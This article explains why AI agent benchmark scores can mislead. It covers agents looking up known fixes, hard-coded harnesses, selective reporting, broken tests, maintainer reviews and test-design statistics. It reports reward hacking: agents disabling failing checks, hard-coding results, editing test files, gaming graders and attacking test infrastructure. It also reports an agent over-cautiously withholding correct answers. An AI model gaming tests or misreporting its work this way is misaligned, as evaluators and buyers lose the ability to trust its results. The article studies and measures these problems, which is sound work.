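*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a later study by Naman Jain, found far more cases of agents looking up known fixes. Jain works at Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own model, Composer. An auditing model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix, usually from the web and sometimes from the project's stored history of changes. When Jain deleted that history and blocked nearly all web access, Opus 4.8's score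 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

The 63% figure greatly overstates how much the lookups added to the score. It corresponds to about 55% of all tasks, but Opus 4.8 lost only 14 points without access, so it could evidently solve roughly three quarters of those tasks by itself. Reading logs shows how often an agent takes a shortcut, but measuring how much the shortcut raises the score requires a second run without it.

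Lookups can also change the ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points with open access but trailed by 4.5 points without it.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it promotes its own private benchmark, but its model Composer had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro. The study's methods are a stronger reason for caution. Jain used copies of the tasks from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed later changes from the stored history. Lookup attempts also became more common when the model was prompted to keep working without stopping. Blocking the web removes documentation that a programmer would normally read, so some of the lost points may have been fairly earned. But the block doesn't stop a model from using what it memorized in training, so even the 73.0% could be too high.

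### Rules written for the test

A developer can also build knowledge of the tasks into the harness. Kapoor and colleagues cite STeP, the agent with hard-coded rules that topped WebArena's leaderboard in 2024. It scored 35.8% on the benchmark's 812 tasks, more than twice the score of the best agent in the paper that introduced WebArena and over 10 points above the next-best agent on the leaderboard.

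STeP's developers wrote its policies for the kinds of task that WebArena contains. For example, several tasks require the agent to open a user's profile on the simulated Reddit, and STeP's policy was to add "/user/" and the username to the site's address. This works only while the site keeps that address format. A single task may need dozens of such policies, and each one adds to the risk of failure, as each step does in any long task.

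Kapoor and colleagues did not accuse STeP's developers of cheating. STeP was designed to combine small policies for a fixed set of tasks known in advance, and writing those policies by hand makes sense for that purpose. A company that fills in the same ten forms every day might want such an agent. The 35.8% on the leaderboard becomes misleading when a buyer takes it as a measure of skill on the web in general. Kapoor and colleagues expected STeP to do drastically worse on new sites, but they gave no measured score for it there.

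The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* gives a rough idea of how much a specialized harness can help. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, a harness made for the benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, the specialized harness did better in 11 of 12. Much of that advantage could come from tools suited to the task, which a buyer may also be able to use.

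A less excusable fault is that the official code for τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, included an agent whose prompt had actual test tasks among its worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this only when they searched the logs of runs they had already paid for, and they discarded the results.

### Keeping the best score

Public benchmarks are a convenient way for developers to choose among the many models, prompts and training sets they try. Part of the top version's lead is luck, as with the best of eight agents in ALFWorld, and luck matters more on small benchmarks. The best of 20 equally good versions, each with a 70% chance of success on every task, will score about 82% on average with 50 tasks but only 74% with 500. Running the chosen version again removes this error.

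When Kapoor and colleagues reran published agents five times in 2024, many of the published scores were higher than the best of the five runs. Some published scores for baselines, the simple agents used for comparison, were lower than the worst of five. A single run reported without selection has a one-in-six chance of beating five others, so a few such cases could be due to chance. The fact that there were many suggests selective reporting, though differences in setup could also contribute.

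A public benchmark score can also overstate reliability if the developer chose training tasks because they raise that score. The agent really does get better at that kind of task, so the gain will show up in every rerun, but it may not extend to other work. Testing whether it does requires tasks that the developer has never been able to optimize for.

CAISI (2026) included PortBench, a benchmark it built and has not published, in its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. In PortBench, agents have to rewrite command-line tools in another programming language.

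| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (unpublished) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 |

The four models' scores are within 8 points of one another on the public test but span 37 points on the unpublished one. PortBench is a different kind of task, with its own difficulty and partial credit, so the last column doesn't measure how much each developer overfitted. DeepSeek's model lost no more than GPT-5.4 mini did, so these two columns are no reason to single out DeepSeek.

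The choice of benchmarks seems to have affected DeepSeek's apparent standing. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released about two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was about level with GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them based on the results.

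Results on individual tests also suggest that familiar material raises scores. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 by 1 to 5 points on four of CAISI's five science and mathematics tests, all built from public or published material. It trailed by 16 points on PortBench and by 17 on the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. But the tests also cover different subjects, and V4 Pro may simply be better at mathematics than at programming and puzzles. Comparing the models on public and unpublished tasks of the same kind would separate the two explanations.

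### Easier conditions than the job

Even without leaks or tuning, a benchmark can test agents under easier conditions than real work. For SWE-bench Verified, engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and kept 500, rejecting those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. This made the benchmark fairer, but Epoch AI points out that it also biased the sample of real programming toward clearly written problems. A buyer's own bug reports may well resemble the rejected problems.

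Simulated environments can also be easier than real ones. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had taken over a simulated company network in 1 of 10 attempts, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI caution that the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that its designers had deliberately left a way in. The result is therefore evidence about small, weakly defended networks.

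Automatic scoring misses any failure that its tests don't check for. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the maintainers changed along with their fix, and *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) notes that these files may not cover everything the agent's code affects. An agent can therefore fix the reported bug, break something elsewhere and still pass.

Scoring also tends to treat all failures alike. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web agent gets zero whether it declines to answer or leaks the user's credit card number. In their logs, some agents booked flights with the wrong card. Two agents with the same success rate may therefore pose very different risks.

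Retrying is easy in a test, particularly when the task comes with a way to check the answer. It is harder in real use, where a flight-booking agent might buy another ticket with each try. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, went from almost no correct solutions to over 15% with 1,000 tries per problem and over 30% with a million. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Kapoor and colleagues found that retrying GPT-4 up to five times, with a little more randomness each time, did about as well as the most elaborate agents of 2024. The problems came with example tests, so the program could check each attempt and retry if it failed.

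### Satisfying the scorer

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task, which CAISI calls *grader gaming*. In one of CAISI's security tests, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular software flaw to put a server into an endless loop. Instead, it sent the server an endless stream of random data. The attempt passed because the scoring program checked only whether the server had stopped responding.

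CAISI found that o4-mini passed 5 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks with code that would not work as a real fix, which added one percentage point to its score. In one task, a bug made a check in the program fail, and the agent disabled the check. CAISI found no such passes by the four other models whose logs it searched, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Kapoor and colleagues also saw agents write plausible-looking results directly into their code to pass the tests on CORE-Bench and SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming.

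Attempts to cheat are much more common than successes. In July 2026, UK AISI published how often models broke the rules of its security tests, for example by attacking the test infrastructure or searching for answers online. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Each rate has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the difference between the two GPT models could be due to chance.

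UK AISI reads the logs by hand before it publishes a capability score, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its results. So the 14% figure doesn't mean that 14% of GPT-5.4's reported successes were false. But an evaluator who looks only at the scores can't tell whether cheating has inflated them.

It is also unclear whether the problem grows as models become more capable. Jain concluded that newer, more sophisticated models exploit benchmarks far more, although the GPT models in his runs showed smaller gaps. The Decoder reports that UK AISI found no clear link between ability and cheating, and attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models. The two studies tested different kinds of task and counted different things.

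Some loopholes are easy to close. Several models edited SWE-bench's test files to make their code pass, but the edits had no effect because the scorer restores the original files before scoring. For other loopholes, CAISI uses language models to read every log and people to confirm the successful cases, though it warns that this method can still miss some.

### When scores are too low

Faulty tests can also reject good work. In the same 2026 report on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

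- 35.5% had tests that demanded a particular way of writing the fix. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report.
- 18.8% had tests for features that the report never asked for.
- 5.1% had other faults.

That is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5 to 10%. If an agent could pass none of these tasks honestly, its highest possible score would be about 84%.

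GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required an `edit_only` setting, which the bug report did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it drew the setting from training data about a later version of Django. This contamination helped it pass tests that would have rejected other correct solutions.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and engineers in a separate review judged 34.1% broken. The best reported score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

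These figures imply that models can pass broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some have tests so loose that an incomplete fix can pass, but the two reviews put only 4.1% and 9.4% of the benchmark mainly in that group. In either review, a model with the top score must also have passed some tasks with other faults, perhaps because it guessed, remembered or looked up what the tests required.

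Weak harnesses and small computing budgets also hold scores down. In February 2026, Epoch AI improved its harness for SWE-bench Verified, updated the test environments and changed the limits on how much text a model can process. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that performance rose significantly, even though Epoch AI blocks web access and deletes later changes from each project's history. UK AISI has warned that tests with small computing budgets can understate the risk from models with hacking skills, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

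Agents sometimes fail because of the instructions or the software. On three of the benchmarks in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. AssistantBench tells agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 was sometimes so cautious in following this instruction that it withheld correct answers it had found.

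Most benchmarks also test the agent working alone, while a real user can point out mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on a set of hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. Part of that success is due to the person, but a buyer whose staff will supervise the agent may care more about the higher figure.

Errors in the two directions do not simply cancel out. Let *q* be the share of tasks that an agent really completes, *f* the chance that the scorer rejects good work, and *g* the chance that it accepts a failed or unearned attempt. The reported score is then

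$$S = q(1-f) + (1-q)\,g$$

With *f* = 15% and *g* = 10%, an agent that actually completes 90% of the tasks scores 77.5%, and one that completes 30% scores 32.5%. The test understates the strong agent's completion rate, overstates the weak agent's, and narrows the gap between them from 60 percentage points to 45. This could be one reason SWE-bench Verified separated CAISI's four models so little.

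If *g* is the same for every agent, it doesn't change their ranking. But contamination and lookups make *g* differ between agents, which is how Composer 2.5 could overtake Opus 4.6. An audit of tasks that agents often fail, like OpenAI's in February, mostly finds cases that count towards *f*, so estimating *g* requires checking the successes too.

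## How large is the drop from benchmark to real work?

"The gap between benchmarks and real work" can refer to any of three comparisons. The table shows them for an agent that fixes software bugs.

| Comparison | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same tasks, stricter standard | The judge | Project maintainers review fixes that passed a benchmark's tests |
| New tasks from the same field | The tasks, and usually the scoring | The agent gets bugs from a company's own software |
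| People's output | Whether people can use the agent | Developers fix bugs with and without the agent |

Only grading the same work again by a stricter standard measures a drop directly, because nothing but the grading changes. A lower score on new tasks could come from harder tasks, stricter scoring or a real weakness in the agent. Studies of people's output measure time or finished work, so a benchmark score can't be subtracted from their results.

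### Would the maintainers accept the code?

In March 2026, METR published a study of whether the people who run the projects in SWE-bench Verified would accept patches (proposed code changes) that had passed the benchmark's tests. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

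The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted, and this time they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each agent's acceptance rate by 68%. If 60% of an agent's patches passed the tests and the maintainers accepted 24%, the adjusted acceptance rate would be 24/0.68, or about 35%, and the gap would be 25 percentage points instead of 36.

Across the five models, adjusted acceptance averaged 24.2 points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7. The unadjusted gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed.

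Some of those patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. To check whether the maintainers were rejecting patches over minor details, METR also counted as passing every patch that the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this lower bar, but the agents' adjusted scores were still only about half of their automatic scores.

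The gap is less certain than it appears from METR's standard error, which leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. With 47 patches, that baseline has a standard error of about 7 points. In the example above, a baseline of 61% would shrink the gap to 21 points, and a baseline of 75% would widen it to 28. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches, which would make the agents look worse.

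The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so pytest's large gap could be due to a strict reviewer as much as to the project itself. The SWE-bench audits in the previous section found tests that reject good patches. METR assumed there were none, though its own small check found one such case among 27 issues.

The same verdicts have a much larger effect on time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts. METR considers these estimates unstable because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but it is confident that the tests overstate the horizon by a lot.

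METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. All the patches came from one harness, the issues were old, and the maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks. The drop might be much smaller than 24 points at a company whose developers send patches back for revision.

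The study also provides little evidence about newer models. Acceptance seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

### Everyday tasks in messy folders

Maintainers can review only work that someone has already asked an agent to do, and SWE-bench covers a narrow kind of work. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) built 100 new tasks based on what people ask personal assistants to do. They sorted more than 10 million real requests into groups, and developers wrote a task and a set of files for common kinds of request. The typical task comes with 188 files, such as emails, receipts and saved web pages, some of which are out of date.

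Twelve models attempted the tasks in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each. One model did not run in one of the harnesses. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 62.5% of its attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 61.4%. The weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, succeeded in 18.8%.

An attempt passes only if it meets every requirement. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that four people can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that settled the budget and timing. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but an email shows that it is closed for a private event. All the models together chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed in only 152. In 331 attempts, they failed only because they left out a source.

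The user had asked for those sources, so the failures are real, but someone who only wants dinner would hardly notice them. When Koc and colleagues rescored the results without the requirements to name sources and reject outdated information, Astra's success rate rose from 62.5% to 74.7% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's rose from 35.4% to 58.3%. The stricter standard therefore lowered the weaker model's score by almost twice as many points.

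A lenient standard can hide serious failures too. Of the attempts that met every requirement for correct work, 9.9% broke a safety requirement, for example by revealing private information. On a task about freight bills, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

Astra's 62.5% is better evidence about work with scattered and conflicting records than about an average day's requests. It doesn't estimate how often Astra would satisfy the people behind the 10 million requests, because the benchmark weights each task equally however common the request is, and its designers considered difficulty when they selected tasks. The developers also made up the files.

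### Failures return to the same tasks

ShellBench's repeated attempts show whether an agent fails at random or keeps failing on the same tasks. Astra succeeded at least once in three attempts on 75.1% of tasks and all three times on 48.8%. If it had the same chance of success on every task and its attempts were independent, the formulas for pass@k and pass^k would give

$$1-(1-0.625)^3 \approx 94.7\%, \qquad 0.625^3 \approx 24.4\%$$

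The three published rates are enough to work out how often Astra succeeded exactly once or twice:

| Successes in three attempts | Equal, independent chances | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.9% |
| One | 26.4% | 11.5% |
| Two | 43.9% | 14.8% |
| Three | 24.4% | 48.8% |

If Astra had the same chance of success on every task, it would have mixed results, with both successes and failures, on about 70% of them. It had mixed results on only 26%, so it could do some tasks reliably and almost never do others. Its success rate also varied between harnesses and effort levels, but that variation would raise the expected share of tasks with success on all three attempts by less than one percentage point.

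According to the same figures, an attempt succeeds about 86% of the time after a success on the same task, but only about 23% of the time after a failure. Retrying after a failure is therefore much less useful than the 62.5% average suggests. But someone who gives an agent the same few jobs every week can find out which ones it handles and rely on it for those. Even then, an 86% chance of repeating a success is too low for payments or medical appointments.

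### Five harnesses and one judge

Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 36 points with a different harness, but ShellBench's average scores across five harnesses range only from 42.9% with Claude Code to 45.2% with OpenClaw. All five are finished products that the researchers ran as shipped, so none is as bare as ARC Prize's Standard harness.

The similar averages hide effects in opposite directions. Claude Code lowered the scores of the strongest OpenAI models and raised those of several weaker models:

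| Model | Claude Code | Range in the other harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.4% | 62.4–65.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 62.6–64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 63.0% | 60.0–65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41.9% | 35.9–37.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 39.2% | 30.2–36.6% |

Astra beat Fable by 4.3 points in the harness Pi but trailed it by 7.6 in Claude Code, so a buyer choosing between them needs to know the harness. The choice of model does explain about 96% of the variation across all combinations of model and harness, but that's partly because the sample includes very weak models. Among the five best models, the choice of model explains 66% and the harness 17%.

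Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 90 of the 100 tasks, and code tests scored the other ten. People checked 278 of GPT-6.1 Sol's verdicts on single requirements and agreed with 89.9%. They overturned 16 of its 80 fail verdicts but only 12 of its 198 pass verdicts. An attempt must meet every requirement to pass, so one mistaken fail verdict is enough to reject an attempt that met them all.

Nobody checked the judge's verdicts on whole attempts against human verdicts. In a separate test, the judge graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly and gave 6 of them both a pass and a fail. Such inconsistency would create some of Astra's mixed results, so its real successes could be even more concentrated. A requirement that the judge always misreads would have the opposite effect, making a feasible task look impossible.

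Sol was also one of the systems being ranked, and several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw. The top three models were within 1.1 points of each other and the top four harnesses within 0.2, so a small bias could change either ranking. Codex moved from fourth to first among the harnesses when the researchers dropped the requirements about sources and outdated information.

### Projects that take professionals days or weeks

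For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked professionals for projects they had already completed, typically over days or weeks. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks from 55 fields, including finance, law and engineering, and about 90% of the tasks are private. One suitable project would be to insert a running cheetah into a video of a race, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours. For most tasks, a program compares the agent's files with the expert's.

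In June 2026, the best combination was GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, which fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks. The mean score in the last column includes partial credit.

| Group of tasks | Fully completed | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (67 tasks) | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum (55 tasks) | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam (38 tasks) | 0.0% | 11.2% |

The same combination had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench. These tasks are longer than Terminal-Bench's, cover more fields and often require specialist software, so the 58-point difference does not measure how much real work lowers an agent's score.

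The common agents had an average completion rate below 1% in the Last-Exam group. Sun, Han and colleagues describe the group as the hardest tasks, on which most agents complete nothing. If tasks were placed in the group partly because these agents failed them, the near-zero rate partly reflects how the tasks were selected.

When Claude Opus 4.7 failed, about three quarters of the problems came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The researchers attribute this mainly to missing knowledge of the field. About a third of the public tasks mainly require graphical software, but the agents often tried to use their own scripts instead.

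Scores rose quickly after June. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard, which uses the original version, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 34.2%. Its *Knowledge Work* page, which uses version 1.1, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 45.9% and Astra at 42.6%. Astra ran in Codex for both, so its 8-point rise probably comes from the new version or from different settings. Comparing June's 24.0% with 45.9% would therefore overstate how much the models improved.

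### Zero in law

Scores were even lower on GDPx, a test released in November 2026 by SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm that covers chips and AI. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, 14 startups that sell training data to AI companies supplied the tasks. Those startups know which tasks are hard for current models, but they also stand to gain if a test shows that models need more training data.

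The test covers 11 fields, including chip design, software, biology, finance and law, and normally allows eight hours per task. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes one of the finance tasks in GDPx, in which a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million and the agent has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. SemiAnalysis designed GDPx this way because GDPval, OpenAI's earlier test of professional work, puts all the necessary details in the prompt, even though finding them is a large part of many jobs.

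In *Agents' Last Exam*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 had mean scores of about 50–55% in business and law, well above the zeros, but those scores include partial credit and come from different tasks. Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* reports that GDPx scores some fields as pass or fail and others on a continuous scale. If law is pass or fail, an agent that did most of a case correctly would still get zero.

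The number of tasks matters too. An agent with a true success rate of 14% would fail all of 20 independent tasks about 5% of the time. Bad luck is much less likely to explain why every model scored zero, so the law tasks must have been very hard for all of them. These results don't show whether the agents could do simpler legal work, such as checking a lease for missing clauses.

Overall scores would be low even without finance and law. All fields count equally, so leaving out those two would raise Opus 5.5's average only from 12% to about 15%. Safety filters had some effect on the ranking. Tamindir reports that Astra moves into first place without cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where filters held back both Astra and Opus 5.5. Low scores in those fields may reflect the company's restrictions as well as the model's ability.

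### Why a low score is not a forecast

The PYMNTS headline "AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks" presents the results of *Agents' Last Exam* as a failure rate for jobs in general. Yiyou Sun, one of the benchmark's main authors, said its purpose was narrower. It was meant to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027. Long, difficult projects are a fair test of those predictions, because an agent that surpassed people in almost all jobs would have to complete most of them. However, they don't represent a typical week of office work well.

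Suppose an office has 100 assignments, of which 90 take a person one hour and 10 take 40 hours. An agent completes 80% of the short ones and 5% of the long ones. It completes 72.5% of all assignments, but these account for only about 19% of the working hours. It would score 5% on a benchmark with only the long assignments. All three figures are correct, but a buyer who wants to clear a backlog of small requests needs a different one from an economist who wants to know how much labour agents could replace.

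All-or-nothing scoring makes the drop look larger. The best model met every requirement on only 3% of tasks in AA-Briefcase, a set of projects with thousands of scattered files, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. An agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 30 requirements would meet all of them on about 4% of tasks. Its drafts could save an expert many hours, or waste them if the mistakes are hard to find.

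Scores on professional tasks can also make agents look more useful than they are. *APEX-Agents* (2026) is a benchmark of 480 banking, consulting and law tasks that experienced professionals estimated would take them one to two hours each. It gives agents the files and software for each task in a prepared workspace, whereas in real work someone has to decide what needs doing and gather what the agent needs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed APEX-Agents, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that agents could take over a whole profession.

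### Do people get more done?

Even a benchmark that perfectly sampled someone's work would leave out the time that person spends instructing the AI, checking its results and fixing its mistakes. METR measured the total effect of AI on completion time in a field experiment with tools from early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI.

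The slowdown surprised METR partly because the best models at the time could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own. METR finds it slightly less surprising in light of the maintainers' reviews.

A simple model shows how rejected patches can turn a gain into a loss. Let *T* be the time a developer needs to fix a bug alone, *r* the time needed to instruct the agent and review its patch, and *p* the chance that the patch is good enough. If the developer starts again after every bad patch, the expected time is

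$$r + (1-p)\,T$$

With *T* = 60 minutes and *r* = 25 minutes, the agent saves time only if *p* is above 25/60, or about 42%. In the earlier example, 60% of patches passed the tests but the adjusted acceptance rate was 35%. Using the test pass rate as *p* gives an average of 49 minutes per bug, a saving of 11, while using the acceptance rate gives 64 minutes, a loss of 4. Developers can often repair a bad patch instead of starting again, which would reduce the loss.

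The experiment compares what the same developers do with and without AI, which neither maintainers' reviews nor harder benchmarks can do. But it covers a small group working on code they already knew, so they had less to gain from help than newcomers would. The tools are also well over a year old. If newer agents write acceptable patches more often, or if developers have become quicker at checking them, the same experiment could now show a speedup.

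## How should an evaluator design and analyze such a test?

Most buyers can't run a field experiment like METR's, but they can design a test around the job they want the agent to do. Suppose a travel agency wants an LLM agent to change customers' bookings on suppliers' websites. The developer tuned the agent on airline sites, and the agency wants to use it on hotel sites too.

| Step | What the travel agency does |
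|---|---|
| 1. State the intended use | Sets a target: the agent changes at least 60% of hotel bookings correctly without help |
| 2. List the likely shifts | Expects new websites, new kinds of request and more hard requests than in the airline test |
| 3. Build a grid | Plans a number of tasks for each combination of domain (airlines, hotels) and difficulty (easy, medium, hard) |
| 4. Reserve whole domains | Keeps every hotel task away from the developer and from anyone who writes the agent's prompts |
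| 5. Fix the harness and budget | Uses the same tools, prompts, reasoning effort, step limit and spending limit throughout |
| 6. Label difficulty independently | Times its own staff on the tasks and ignores the agent's results |
| 7. Run each task several times | Makes three fresh attempts per task |
| 8. Write down the analysis | Chooses the main figure, the weights and the treatment of crashed runs before seeing any results |

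An evaluator can start by defining exactly what the target measures. Zhang and colleagues suggest placing each claim in a hierarchy, such as web tasks, then travel, then ticket booking. Their example guarantee is that an agent completes bookings on at least 80% of airline websites without human help. This target is a share of websites, so a thousand tasks on one site would hardly test it. Even if the agent worked on 16 of 20 randomly chosen sites, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such sites where it works would be about 58% to 92%.

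Keeping the harness constant is difficult. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies change the model behind a given name without notice. If the agency tests airlines in March and hotels in May, such a change could look like an effect of the new domain. The agency can avoid this by running both sets of tasks in mixed order over the same few days. It should also record costs. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

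The last step prevents the agency from choosing a favourable comparison afterwards. Three domains, three buckets and two harnesses give 18 scores to compare with a target. If the comparisons are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 60%.

### Why did the score fall?

On airline sites, the agent completes 95% of easy tasks, 70% of medium tasks and 25% of hard tasks. The airline test is 50% easy, 35% medium and 15% hard, so the overall score is

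$$0.50 \times 95 + 0.35 \times 70 + 0.15 \times 25 = 75.75\%$$

The agency's own requests are 20% easy, 40% medium and 40% hard. The agent also does worse at each difficulty level on hotel sites, where it succeeds on 90% of easy requests, 55% of medium ones and 15% of hard ones.

| | Test mix (50/35/15) | Agency's mix (20/40/40) |
|---|---|---|
| Airline sites | 75.75% | 57% |
| Hotel sites | 66.5% | 46% |

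The score falls by 29.75 points from the top left of the table to the bottom right. If $w_b$ and $w'_b$ are the shares of bucket *b* in the old and new mix, and $s_b$ and $s'_b$ are the old and new success rates, the fall splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\sum_b (w_b - w'_b)\,s_b}_{\text{mix: } 18.75} + \underbrace{\sum_b w'_b\,(s_b - s'_b)}_{\text{domain: } 11}$$

This version changes the mix first and the domain second. In the opposite order, the domain accounts for 9.25 points and the mix for 20.5. The results differ because moving to hotels hurts performance more on medium and hard tasks than on easy ones, and the agency's mix has more medium and hard tasks. Neither order is more correct, so the agency should choose one in advance or report both.

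Either way, about two thirds of the fall comes from the mix. The agency could have predicted that part from the airline results and its own records, without running any hotel tasks. Only the domain effect requires a new test. The split assumes that each bucket is equally hard on both kinds of site. Otherwise, some of the apparent domain effect reflects a difference in difficulty.

### How many tasks?

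Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. If an agent passes a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 60% on 50 tasks has a standard error of 6.9 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 74%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that is more accurate for small samples, runs from 46% to 72%. The choice of interval matters more for extreme scores. If an agent fails all of 20 tasks, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, as if success were impossible, while the Wilson interval extends up to 16%.

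Comparing two scores takes many more tasks. Suppose the agency wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 60% and 50% (80% *power*), while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. For two separate groups of tasks, it needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5)}{0.1^2} \approx 385$$

tasks in each group. With 50 tasks per group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 27 points or more.

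Comparing two agents takes fewer tasks when both attempt the same ones. Miller recommends subtracting their results task by task, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. If the two agents' results have a correlation of 0.5, about 193 tasks are enough. This method doesn't help to compare results on airline tasks with results on hotel tasks, because the tasks differ.

Grouping tasks into difficulty buckets reduces the number of tasks needed to detect a domain effect. In the example, the agency would need about 320 tasks per domain to detect the 11-point effect by comparing plain averages. It would need about 220 per domain if it set the number of tasks in each bucket to match its own mix of difficulties and compared the domains bucket by bucket.

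The number of hard tasks matters because it affects the precision of the estimate. Hard tasks make up 40% of the agency's work, but only 15 of the 100 airline tasks in the test mix. An estimate of 57% from those 100 tasks has a standard error of 5.5 points. With 20 easy, 40 medium and 40 hard tasks, the standard error would be 4.1 points.

### Repeated runs and related tasks

Repeated runs show whether an agent succeeds consistently, but they are a poor substitute for more tasks. If the agency runs each of *n* tasks *K* times, the variance of the average score is

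$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{tasks}} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right)$$

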